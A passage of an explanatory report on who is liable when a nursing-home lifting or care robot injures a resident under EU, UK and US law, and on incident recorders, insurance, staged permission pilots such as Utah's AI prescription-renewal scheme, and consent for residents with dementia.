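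Courts had already eased the burden of proof for some medical devices. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that when a group of pacemakers or implanted defibrillators had a potential fault, all the devices in that group could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device had the fault. If courts treated an update the same way, a resident in one home could cite falls in another as evidence.

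#### What the missing trial does to her claim

A resident whom the robot suddenly drops hardly needs a clinical trial to support her claim, because the malfunction is obvious. If the robot's grip gradually damages her thin skin instead, her lawyer would need to compare residents lifted by the robot with residents lifted by staff, since nursing home residents get skin damage anyway. A court can order the manufacturer to hand over such a study only if one exists. If no safety rule required a trial, the lack of one doesn't create a presumption that the robot was defective.

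The missing trial also limits the manufacturer's defences. Article 11 excuses a company if scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the company controlled the product. This means the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. If a few months of supervised lifts would have exposed the weak arm, the defence should fail. Member states can abolish this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

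#### What she can recover

The manufacturer must compensate the resident for material losses such as medical costs. Whether it must also compensate her for pain depends on national law. Neither a clause in her contract with the home nor a national ceiling can reduce what the manufacturer owes her. She normally has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. Her right to compensation expires ten years after the robot reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

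Personal injury now explicitly includes psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised and affects the person's general health. A resident who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder and screams whenever staff try to lift her could claim for that, but not one who is upset for a week. The rule may work badly for people with advanced dementia, because their fear is easily mistaken for a symptom of the dementia.

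Under Article 13, a manufacturer that is liable for a resident's injury owes her the full amount even if a slow nurse or careless manager contributed to the accident. This holds even if the person overseeing the robot takes the moral blame. The manufacturer may recover part of the money from the home under national law.

### The software supplier and the importer

The company that wrote the arm-control program is also liable if a defect in the program made the robot defective. The resident can claim the whole sum from either that company or the manufacturer, and the two can then divide it between themselves. The software company has one defence that the manufacturer lacks, that the fault lay in the robot's design or in the manufacturer's instructions. If the manufacturer had told it to raise the speed beyond what the motors could hold, the software company would probably not be liable.

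A small software firm can agree with the manufacturer that the manufacturer won't try to recover compensation from the firm. The resident can still sue both. If the manufacturer had built the robot with free software that volunteers wrote outside any business, she could sue only the manufacturer.

The importer matters because a judgment against a company on another continent may be hard to enforce. Under Article 8, if the manufacturer is outside the Union, the importer is also liable, and so is any representative the manufacturer has formally appointed in the Union. If neither exists, a company that handles warehousing and dispatch can be liable. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name one of these companies, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.

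### The care provider and the nurse

National law, rather than the directive, covers the home's own carelessness, and in most countries the resident has to prove fault. Her best evidence is the care assistant's report that the robot's arm was dipping. A careful manager would have stopped using the robot until someone had inspected it, so it would not have lifted the resident two weeks later.

The resident could also argue that the home was careless to buy a robot that nobody had tested on frail people, but this is harder to prove. Courts commonly judge professionals by what others in the field do, so the manager's decision might not look careless if every home in the region bought untested robots. The resident would also have to show that asking about trials would have prevented the injury. The manager might have asked, learned that there were none, and still reasonably bought the robot to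 protect her staff from back injuries.

A home that changes a robot can legally become its manufacturer. If the home hired a technician to replace the arm program with one the original manufacturer had not approved, and then put the robot back into service, it could be strictly liable under the directive.

Some countries hold care providers to a stricter standard. In 2011 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a 13-year-old boy burned during surgery in Besançon by a faulty heated mattress that the hospital had not made. It held that the 1985 directive did not cover providers that merely use defective equipment, and that France could make the hospital pay without proof of fault as long as the hospital could pursue the manufacturer. Latvia's new law also covers services that can affect people's health, without proof of fault, according to the parliamentary notice *Stiprina patērētāju tiesības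 saņemt atlīdzību par kaitējumu*. In Latvia, the resident might therefore have a claim against the home even without the care assistant's report.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims of this kind. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's proven fault caused an AI system's harmful output, and order disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). The withdrawal matters little in this accident, because the link between ignoring the report and the fall is plain. It would matter more if the home had trained its staff badly and nobody could tell whether better training would have prevented the fall.

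The nurse could be liable only if she did something a competent nurse would not have done. She made the usual checks and could not have stopped a sudden drop. Even if she had skipped the checks, the resident would normally sue the employer, which has more money and in most legal systems has to pay for its staff's carelessness at work.

### Harm that fits no claim

Defectiveness under the directive concerns safety, not "fitness for use". If a companion robot relieves nobody's loneliness, the home could complain to the seller under its contract, but the residents have no product claim. A resident probably has no product claim either if a transfer robot works properly but lifts her so often that she stops using her legs and can no longer stand. Any claim she has would be against the home, for failing to keep up her exercises.

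Products meant to prevent harm are an exception. If a fall detector gives no alert while a resident lies on the floor all night, that failure counts toward a finding that it was defective. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. The rule would not cover a device whose maker never claimed it could detect falls, so the stated purpose matters here too.

Product liability law does not clearly cover bad advice from a robot. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is still not a product, but software is. If a companion robot tells a resident to double her tablets, the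 maker will no doubt cite the newspaper case and argue that the advice is only information. But software generates that advice, so a court could reasonably find that the software was unsafe.

### How many countries are ready

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most will probably be late. At the end of the summer, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had draft laws, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October and Latvia's parliament adopted one on 29 October, bringing the total to at least five of the 27 member states. Trackers lag behind, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) still listed only Hungary and Croatia as finished on 3 November.

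The proposed start date for Sweden's bill is 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not published a draft, but that the responsible department expected to meet the deadline.

Delay matters to the resident because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it is part of national law. If her country had not yet added it when the home bought its robot, a court would have to apply the old national rules, interpreting them in line with the directive as far as their wording allowed. Her claim could then fail because an update introduced the fault.

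Even the finished laws will differ. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Finland and Sweden have left the word "excessive" out of their rules on how much difficulty a claimant must face before a court eases the burden of proof. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this, since it generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules.

### The same fall in the United Kingdom

In Birmingham, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 would apply. It also imposes strict liability, but a producer has a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product. The robot was sound in March and the fault came in September, so the manufacturer would have a good defence to the strict claim. The resident would then have to prove that the manufacturer was careless in preparing or testing the update, and the lack of a trial could help her do so.

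The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, could change this. The Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, provisionally proposes to:

- treat software and AI systems as products, however the company delivers them;
- clarify who is liable after a substantial modification;
- add a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for exceptional difficulties of proof;
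- create a new framework for compensating psychiatric harm.

It would keep the existing defences but update them for digital products, so the wording of the defence about later defects will decide a case like this one. Its final report is due in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Northern Ireland must implement the EU directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, though Eversheds Sutherland saw no significant progress there by September. A resident in Belfast could eventually have a much stronger claim than one in Birmingham after the same fall.

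Comparative data can decide a claim, as it did in the English case *Gee v DePuy* (2018), where 312 people with metal-on-metal artificial hips sued the manufacturer. The judge compared how often surgeons had to replace these hips with the rates for other hips available at the time. She found that the claimants had not proved an abnormal risk, and they lost. She could make the comparison because national registries had recorded thousands of hip operations. No such record exists for lifting robots, so neither side could rely on one.

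### The same fall in the United States

American liability law is mostly state law, and the fall could lead to three overlapping claims. The resident could sue the home for malpractice, meaning careless professional care, or for unsafe premises if a sloping floor had tipped the robot. She could also sue the manufacturer over a defective product. Whether a claim counts as malpractice matters because many states require an expert's report early in malpractice cases, set shorter deadlines for filing them or cap the damages.

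Claims about equipment that supports patients are especially hard to classify. In *Marks v. St. Luke's Episcopal Hospital*, a patient in Texas fell when the footboard of his hospital bed came loose. The state's supreme court first treated this as an ordinary claim, then reheard the case and decided in 2010 that it was a health care claim. The patient therefore lost, because he had not served his expert report in time. A lawyer for our resident would be wise to file an expert report even if she brings the case as an ordinary claim.

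She could argue that the manufacturer built this robot wrongly, designed it unsafely or gave inadequate warnings. Courts usually treat care providers as suppliers of a service, so strict liability generally doesn't extend to the home. No court seems to have published a judgment yet about a care robot dropping someone, but a case about a surgical robot suggests how hard such claims can be to prove. Roland Mracek's prostate operation in Pennsylvania was interrupted when the robot displayed error messages and would not work. He sued the maker without an expert to explain what was wrong with the robot or how it had injured him. A federal court rejected his claim in 2009, and an appeal court agreed in 2010. An EU court applying the new rules might well have presumed a defect, but he would still have needed to link it to his injuries.

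Another case about the same type of robot may help care homes. In 2017 Washington's supreme court held that the manufacturer had to warn both the surgeon and the hospital that bought the robot about its risks. By the same reasoning, a company that sold a home a lifting robot without disclosing that it had been tried only on mannequins might face a claim for failure to warn.

Light regulation leaves manufacturers more exposed to lawsuits. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that the strictest form of FDA approval, which requires clinical evidence for most high-risk devices, blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. Patient lifts are exempt from FDA review before sale, so their makers don't get that protection. They can avoid a clinical trial, but they may have to pay damages if a lift injures a resident.

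Alarm cases tend to end in settlements, which set no legal precedent. In 2011, the Boston Globe reported that Massachusetts General Hospital had agreed to pay $850,000 after a patient died while the crisis alarm on his heart monitor was switched off.

### What insurance adds

Insurance makes it more likely that a liable company can pay. The manufacturer would normally have product liability cover, and the home would have its own policy for injuries to residents. But these policies pay only what the insured company legally owes, so the resident gets nothing from them if nobody is liable.

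The directive doesn't require companies to buy insurance, but EU medical device law requires manufacturers to have enough financial cover for product claims, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company. That rule doesn't cover a transfer robot sold as machinery. If the manufacturer goes bankrupt, the importer may still pay. After that, member states may use compensation schemes for victims, but they don't have to set one up.

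Every policy has a maximum payout and a list of exclusions, and some now exclude AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. They concern systems that create content such as text, images or sound. That description fits a companion robot that runs on a language model but probably not a program that moves a robot's arms, though an insurer facing a large claim might argue otherwise. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion of any use of AI for some of its professional and management policies.

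In Germany, the trade magazine AssCompact's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns that the new product liability law may leave gaps in businesses' existing insurance policies, and urges brokers to check for them before a claim arises. Many policies predate robots that decide their own movements, so a home should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers injuries caused by one.

Insurers also have trouble pricing the risk without clinical validation. Suppose each fall costs €10,000 on average, an invented figure. The example home makes 58,400 transfers a year, so its expected annual cost is €584,000 if the robot drops a resident once in 1,000 lifts, €58,400 if once in 10,000, and €584 if once in a million. An insurer that can't tell these robots apart will charge a high premium or exclude the risk. A manufacturer could use good data to negotiate a lower premium, which gives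 it a commercial reason to run a trial that isn't legally required.

New Zealand avoids much of this litigation. Its public accident scheme covers people injured in accidents regardless of fault, and in return they generally can't sue for compensation. The resident would get treatment and support without having to prove anything about the software. But the manufacturer would face less financial pressure to fix the arm unless a regulator stepped in.

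### Does strict liability make robots safer?

The argument for strict liability is that the company best able to prevent falls should pay for them. If each fall costs €10,000, an invented figure, a robot that drops a resident once in every 10,000 lifts costs its maker €58,400 a year in the example home. A grip sensor that halved the falls would save the company €29,200 a year, so it should fit the sensor if it costs less than that. Strict liability gives the company this incentive even if no regulator has thought of the sensor.

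But strict liability works only if injured people claim. If one resident in ten claimed, the saving would shrink to €2,920, and a sensor costing €5,000 a year would no longer pay for itself. A Harvard study of New York hospitals in 1984 found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a malpractice claim. Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence, but nursing-home residents face other obstacles. They may not remember the accident, they depend on the home they would be complaining about, and courts award them less because they have no wages to lose and fewer years to live.

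Critics fear that the threat of lawsuits keeps useful machines off the market. The best evidence comes from medical implants. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied a period around 1990 when American suppliers of plastics suddenly faced a greater risk of being sued over implants made with their materials. Inventors then patented far fewer implants. The suppliers earned little from implants and had much to lose, so it made sense for them to leave the market. A company that licenses a general-purpose AI model to a small robot maker might think the same way. The directive's waiver addresses this problem for small software firms but not for large suppliers.

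Liability doesn't always have this effect. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more research spending, and only very high costs were associated with less. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, calls the directive a largely sensible adaptation, but wants the government to monitor its economic effects and seek corrections before the first official evaluation, due from December 2030.

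For a robot that can drop people, the case for strict liability seems stronger. A company that would leave the market if it had to pay for its robot's defects is asking residents to bear that cost. It is less clear whether liability encourages testing, because a company that runs a trial creates documents that a court can order it to disclose. Skipping trials backfires after a sudden fall, when the court may presume a defect and the company will need data to rebut the presumption. But slow harms such as skin damage or lost mobility don't trigger the presumption, so a manufacturer may be legally safer if it never tests for them.

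## Incident records and permission by stages

Every lift a robot makes in a nursing home is evidence of how well it works, but most of that evidence is lost unless something records it. Good records let a home start a robot under close supervision and relax that supervision as results come in. Without them, the home can't tell a year of safe lifts from a year in which staff quietly corrected the robot's mistakes.

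### What a recorder should store

Researchers in Munich are developing GARMI, a humanoid robot for nursing care. In the Responsible Robotics project, engineers, sociologists and ethicists there worked with a legal team from the University of Graz on a data recorder for the robot. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Robotics in nursing care*, the recorder logs all interactions with GARMI and displays them in virtual, anonymised form. In *Data Recording for Responsible Robotics*, Skerlj, Braun and colleagues (2023) drew four technical requirements for the recorder from interviews, fieldwork and legal analysis. They wanted people without technical training to be able to follow what the robot did. After a patient's fall, for example, a daughter could watch a reconstruction instead of relying on the manufacturer's account.

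Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, proposed a standard format for data recorders in social robots. Their model is the flight data recorder, which larger aircraft have carried since 1958. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot. One entry must give the robot's name and manufacturer, and the name and contact details of a responsible person.

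The draft requires much less detail about what the robot does. Each operational entry must carry the time and a checksum for detecting corrupted data, but motor commands, sensor values, the reasons for the robot's decisions and its version number are all optional. The draft had to fit many kinds of robot, but a recorder could comply with it and still be useless for investigating a fall. A full recorder also overwrites its oldest entries, which is a problem if a bruise appears a week after the lift that caused it.

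A lifting robot needs a stricter list of what to record. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that learn, recommends logging versions, observations, proposed and executed actions, authorisations, interventions and outcomes. The table applies this list, with invented readings, to the moment when the left arm of the example home's robot dipped after an update.

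| What the log holds | Entry for this lift | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Arm program installed eight days earlier | Whether the trouble began with the update |
| Sensor readings | Left grip force fell by a third in half a second | Whether the arm weakened or the resident moved |
| Command and actual movement | Commanded height 60 cm, measured height 52 cm | Whether the program or the motor failed |
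| Approval | Care assistant's code, time, wheels and straps checked | Whether someone made the checks |
| Override | Stop button pressed after 0.9 seconds | Whether supervision could have helped |
| Outcome | No injury; skin clear the next morning | Whether the lift did harm |

A person has to supply the last row. A robot can measure its own grip, but its log won't include a skin tear that a nurse finds at bedtime, so somebody has to link the log to the nursing notes.

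So far, researchers have mostly tested these recorders on invented accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a woman called Rose who falls at home. Witnesses are vague about where the robot was, but the recorder's data show that it had been losing its connection to the home's central hub for 24 hours and had asked aloud for help several times. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident and other volunteers investigated it using interviews and the robot's log.

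Rose's case shows why someone should read the log before an accident as well as after it. The robot's calls for help were a warning. A weekly review would have come too late to act on them, but a message to a relative or an agency might have come in time.

### Who has to report an accident

The European Parliament and Council's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires companies that sell medical devices in the European Union to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone dies or suffers an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 days if the public faces a serious threat. A company that is unsure whether an incident counts must report it anyway. Companies must also investigate serious incidents, and tell the authority before altering the device in a way that could spoil later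 analysis. They must also report statistically significant increases in some kinds of less serious incident.

*MDCG 2023-3* (2023), the Medical Device Coordination Group's official guidance, explains that serious incidents include near misses that could have caused serious harm. If the example home's robot were a medical device, its maker might have had to report the dipping arm two weeks before the resident broke her hip.

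All these duties fall on manufacturers of "devices". A lifting robot sold as machinery isn't a device, so its maker would not have to report the dip or even the broken hip under these rules. General product safety law would cover a companion robot sold to families as a consumer product, but its maker would have to report an accident only if it caused death or serious harm.

The United States is stricter about incident reporting, although it requires little evidence before sale. Patient lifts are medical devices there even when they are exempt from premarket notification, so manufacturers must report to the FDA any deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Nursing homes must also report deaths.

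More incident reports don't automatically make devices safer. The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) says that serious incident reports in the EU have risen by more than 20% while corrective actions have risen by only 1%, and concludes that some of the reporting is redundant. Another possible explanation is that companies and authorities don't act on the reports they receive. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing 30 days instead of 15 to report less critical serious incidents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025).

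#### Counting near misses

Accident reports also don't show how much a robot has been used. Three falls could be a bad record over 5,000 lifts but a good one over 500,000. A recorder counts the lifts as they happen. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes something similar for medical software, a log entry each time a system runs, so that regulators could spot errors and near misses in real time.

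Near misses are useful because they are more common than falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that the example home's robot drops a resident once in 10,000 lifts and that staff have to stop or correct it 30 times for every fall. In a 30-day month of 4,800 lifts, the home would expect about 0.5 falls and 14 interventions. If an update doubled both rates, it would expect 1 fall and 29 interventions. One fall would be weak evidence of a change, since 38% of months at the old rate include at least one. But the chance of 29 or more interventions at the old rate is about 1 in 2,000, so that count would give the manager strong evidence within a month that something had changed.

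*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) also recommends logging "unsafe successes", in which a robot finishes the job in a dangerous way, and cases where a person took over too late or unnecessarily. For example, a robot might lift a resident into her chair but scrape her elbow on the bed rail. A log that recorded only whether she reached the chair would omit the scrape.

Intervention rates can mislead because they depend on staff as well as on the robot. A falling rate may mean the robot has improved or tired caregivers have stopped watching. The home can tell the two apart by occasionally planting errors and checking whether staff still catch them.

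### What the record costs in privacy

Filming every lift in the example home would produce about 13 hours of footage a day of residents getting in and out of bed, at five minutes a lift. *Regulating Care Robots* (Blake, 2020), a law review article, compares a robot's access to that of a doctor who installs a video camera in a patient's home and watches her wash. People would be outraged at the doctor, and the robot can record more than the doctor could.

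Removing names would offer limited protection because, with only 40 residents, anyone on the staff could identify a blurred figure from the room and the time. The GARMI display is anonymised for viewers, but anyone investigating a fall has to know who fell.

Staff also lose privacy, because the log would show who approved each lift and how quickly. A manager could use it to rank caregivers or to blame one for a fall that no one could have prevented. Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that workplace data which look harmless separately can form a detailed profile when an employer combines them. Caregivers who expect punishment will also report fewer near misses. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect pilots' reports and remove their names. The regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional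 violations that pilots report promptly.

A care home could make incident records less intrusive by keeping less video than numerical data. Grip forces, heights and times reveal little about a resident's body and could stay on file for a year or more. The robot could save only the 30 seconds or so of video around a stop, a slip or an unusual force reading, and delete the rest the same day. The home could also agree with staff representatives in advance not to use the log for performance ratings. Deleting video would make some accidents harder to explain, especially when harm shows up late, but keeping all of it seems worse for residents.

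### Widening permission for one robot

An incident record is much more useful if it is used to decide what the robot may do next. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels, from T0, where nobody has justified any claim of trustworthiness, to T5, where a robot's permissions are updated as its software and surroundings change. A level applies to a robot doing a particular task in a particular place, and it can't be higher than the weakest part of the safety case allows. The scheme isn't a certificate, and it leaves numerical thresholds to standards for each field.

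For the example home, the scheme might have three stages:

| Stage | Conditions | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the robot back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two caregivers at every lift, a harness on the resident, and only residents whom the physiotherapist has listed | 3,000 lifts without serious harm or a dangerous failure, about 19 days | Any dangerous failure stops use until someone explains it |
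| 2 | One caregiver throughout, harness still on | 30,000 more such lifts, about 188 days, with no rise in interventions | One failure returns it to stage 1; a second ends the trial |
| 3 | One caregiver in the room, no harness | Continued use, with records from several homes | Any serious fall, or new software for the arms |

The count includes dangerous failures because a count of serious harm alone would miss those that the harness kept from injuring the resident. If the robot's arms gave way ten times and the harness caught the resident each time, the home would have no serious harm to report but good reason to send the robot back.

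A stricter failure threshold catches more dangerous robots but also rejects more safe ones. If a good robot fails dangerously once in 100,000 lifts and a bad one once in 10,000, a 30,000-lift trial that rejects a robot after one failure would catch the bad robot 95% of the time but also reject the good one 26% of the time. Requiring two failures would reject the good robot only 4% of the time but miss the bad one in one trial out of five. A two-failure threshold may be acceptable while a harness protects residents, but without the harness they would have good reason to insist on a one-failure threshold.

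The manufacturer loses money if the trial stops, and the manager loses the help she bought the robot for, so neither should choose the threshold for stopping it alone. A regulator or standards body would be better placed to choose, with clinicians and residents' representatives involved. It should do so before the first lift, because after a fall people will find reasons to treat that fall as an exception. Stopping the trial should be easier than restarting it. Under such a rule, a report from one care assistant would have taken the robot out of use in the home where the arm dipped, and a short-staffed manager could not have put it back.

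Permission should also be set separately for each resident. Lifting 30 people who can hold themselves steady does not show that the robot can safely lift a newcomer who has sudden spasms, so it should start at stage 1 with her even if it is at stage 3 with her neighbours.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The best-documented example of permission by stages is a software pilot in Utah. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has run an AI system there that renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 each. The state agreed to suspend certain rules for the pilot. The system can't start new prescriptions, change treatment or handle controlled substances.

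In Utah, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before an AI system may renew prescriptions without them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Accounts differ on later checks. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians review the next 1,000 renewals after they are made, while the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes random checks on about 10%.

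TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the results the state has published for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a physician, who thought this was overcautious in 31% of them. So in about six or seven of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed the prescription but the physician wanted to look into it further, for example with a laboratory test.

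These numbers are useful, and nobody would have had them if the system had gone straight into unsupervised use. But 250 reviews are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if none of them contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1 in 83. Requiring a fixed number of reviews also doesn't establish how much disagreement is too much.

Early on, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In its own analyses, Doctronic rated the reported disagreements between its system and the physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at most. The office had no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit were due in later phases. Progress has been slow. From January to September, the system received 2,317 requests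 and completed fewer than 600 itself, according to company data that journalists obtained and Nonalgorithmic cites.

The pilot also shows that it can be unclear who may stop a trial. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April the board asked for a suspension. The AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, and the pilot continued. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar quoted by TechTarget, finds the contract vague about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. Sending a lifting robot's new arm software back to an earlier permission stage would guard against that.

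Utah seems to have learned from some of this. In October it announced three more health pilots, covering acne treatment, pelvic-floor therapy and prescription renewals. *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA* reports that the companies need written approval from regulators before each later phase. According to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the agreements last 12 months, the state has added a network of outside evaluators, and the new renewal pilot has clearer liability terms. Holland & Knight's alert *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says that clinicians will again review renewals before they reach patients, and only later move to checking them afterwards.

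Moving from review beforehand to review afterwards suits prescriptions, because a physician can often correct a wrong renewal before the patient has taken many tablets. It is poorly suited to lifting, because a review after a fall can protect the next resident but not the one who fell.

### Pilots in Asia and Europe

Japan has used staged permission to reduce staffing. A conventional special nursing home with 26 to 60 residents normally needs at least two care workers at night. In April 2021, after trials in nursing homes, the health ministry lowered this minimum to an average of 1.6 over the night for homes that put monitoring sensors on every bed and give all night staff intercoms. One worker could therefore be alone for part of the night. Before reducing staff, a home must try the sensors for at least three months, and a committee that includes night staff must confirm that residents are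 safe and that the workload has eased.

The home has to keep its usual staffing during those three months, so the trial can show that the sensors work and that staff can use them, but not what happens with fewer people on duty. Three months would also be too short to detect a moderate change in falls. At the rate in the French camera trial, a home of 40 residents would have about 16 falls in that time, and an increase to 20 could easily be due to chance.

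China's industry and civil affairs ministries began a pilot programme for elder-care robots in 2025 that runs until 2027. Developers work with the organisations that will use the robots, and the reported minimum is 200 households for home robots and 20 communities or institutions for others. That is large for care-robot research but too small to exclude uncommon harms. Finding no serious injuries in 200 households would still be consistent with a rate as high as 1.5%.

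Britain's medicines and devices regulator runs the AI Airlock, where companies work with it on the evidence for AI medical devices before wider use. The first round, announced in December 2024, had five products, all software. A lifting robot could join only if it counted as a medical device.

According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026), lawmakers this year postponed the deadline for EU countries to set up national AI sandboxes to 2 August 2027. Companies develop and test AI in these sandboxes under a regulator's supervision. With machinery now largely outside the AI Act, it is unclear how useful the sandboxes will be to makers of lifting robots. Companies that test in a sandbox remain liable for damage they cause to others.

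A lifting robot needs a record of every act, a threshold set by someone independent, and an automatic return to closer supervision. None of these schemes yet combines all three. Utah's comes closest, but it covers a task that involves no physical contact.

### Settling duties before the first lift

In 2020, Blake proposed dividing responsibility for care robots among four groups. Health professionals would revise their ethical codes, reconsider licensing and develop standards for informed consent. Hospitals and nursing homes would use ethics committees. Manufacturers would adopt a code of ethics and design robots to reflect ethical values, and government agencies would regulate. She focused on privacy, confidentiality and autonomy, and left aside safety and liability.

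Dividing duties among four groups makes it harder for any of them to deny responsibility for the robot, but a family still needs to know whom to call. Marciniak notes that the robot, its language model, the cloud service and the care platform may all come from different companies, and argues that one identifiable institution must remain accountable for the complete service. In a nursing home that should be the care provider, because it chose the robot and already has a contract with the family. It can pursue its suppliers afterwards.

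| Who | Duty before the first lift | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Disclose what it has and hasn't tested; promise notice of updates and of falls elsewhere | Disable the robot in every home |
| Care provider | Answer to families for the whole service; fund supervision and a manual alternative | End its use in the home |
| Named clinician | List the residents whom the robot may lift; read the records weekly | Suspend it in the home at once |
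| Care assistant | Learn the checks, the stop control and manual lowering | Refuse or stop any lift |
| Resident or representative | Decide whether to take part | Refuse any lift |
| Regulator | Set the threshold; receive incident reports | Suspend it in every home |

The named clinician might be a physiotherapist or senior nurse. She needs paid hours for the task and the right to suspend the robot without asking the manager. Without these, naming her would only settle in advance who takes the blame. Her name could go in the recorder's required field for a responsible person.

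The purchase contract can require most of this without new legislation. Marciniak recommends that public buyers of AI require logs they can export, access for independent auditors, incident reporting, continuity plans and a credible way to leave the supplier. For a lifting robot, the contract should also let the home delay an update until staff can supervise the first lifts with it. If the manufacturer keeps the logs on its own servers and the home can't copy them, the manufacturer will control the evidence in any investigation of its own robot.

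A single home with 40 residents has little bargaining power, and a manufacturer may refuse the clauses it asks for. Homes that buy together, or through a regional authority, could insist on those clauses and would also pool their incident records.

### When the home needs the robot to succeed

Homes that are short of staff are the most eager for a robot but have the fewest people to supervise it. Having a second caregiver at each five-minute lift would take about 13 staff hours a day in the example home, or roughly 250 hours over the 19 days of stage 1. A home with five vacancies may be tempted to skip the second caregiver and record that one was present.

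Managers also have reasons not to report failures. A dangerous failure would send the robot back to stage 1, just when the home had started to rely on it. Automatic logging helps, since a manager can't easily leave out a lift that the robot recorded. Someone outside the home should count the failures, and whoever funds the pilot should pay for the extra hours. Subsidies that cover the machine but not the supervision make the problem worse. The National Council on Aging (2026), an American non-profit, has called for rigorous, independent evaluations of AI tools in home care for similar reasons.

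Small samples are a harder problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that an absence of recorded harm may reflect light use, cautious operators, poor reporting or luck. One home can reach stage 3 in about seven months, but would need about five years to show that falls are rarer than 1 in 100,000. The later stages therefore only make sense if many homes submit records in the same format, so the recorder standard's optional fields matter here too.

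### Residents who cannot consent

Many of the people a lifting robot would serve have dementia, and some can't weigh up the risks of a trial. Leaving them out would only delay their exposure to the robot's risks, because care homes would use it on them afterwards anyway.

The Medical Device Regulation allows research with people who can't consent only if a legal representative agrees, the study concerns their own condition, and it offers them a direct benefit that outweighs the risk. Researchers must also respect a refusal from anyone able to form an opinion. These rules cover clinical investigations of medical devices, so they don't protect residents who try out a robot sold as machinery. A home that sets up a careful trial of such a robot probably needs ethics review, but a home that buys one and uses it without collecting data may not. Regulators could remove this incentive to skip the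 trial by requiring the same consent for any first use of a robot that bears a person's weight.

The home should also ask for consent again at each change of stage and after any major update. A son who agreed to the robot lifting his mother with two caregivers and a harness has not agreed to one caregiver and no harness. If his mother stiffens or pushes the robot's arms away one morning, staff should lift her by hand that day, even if the consent form allows the robot. The home needs enough people on duty to do this.
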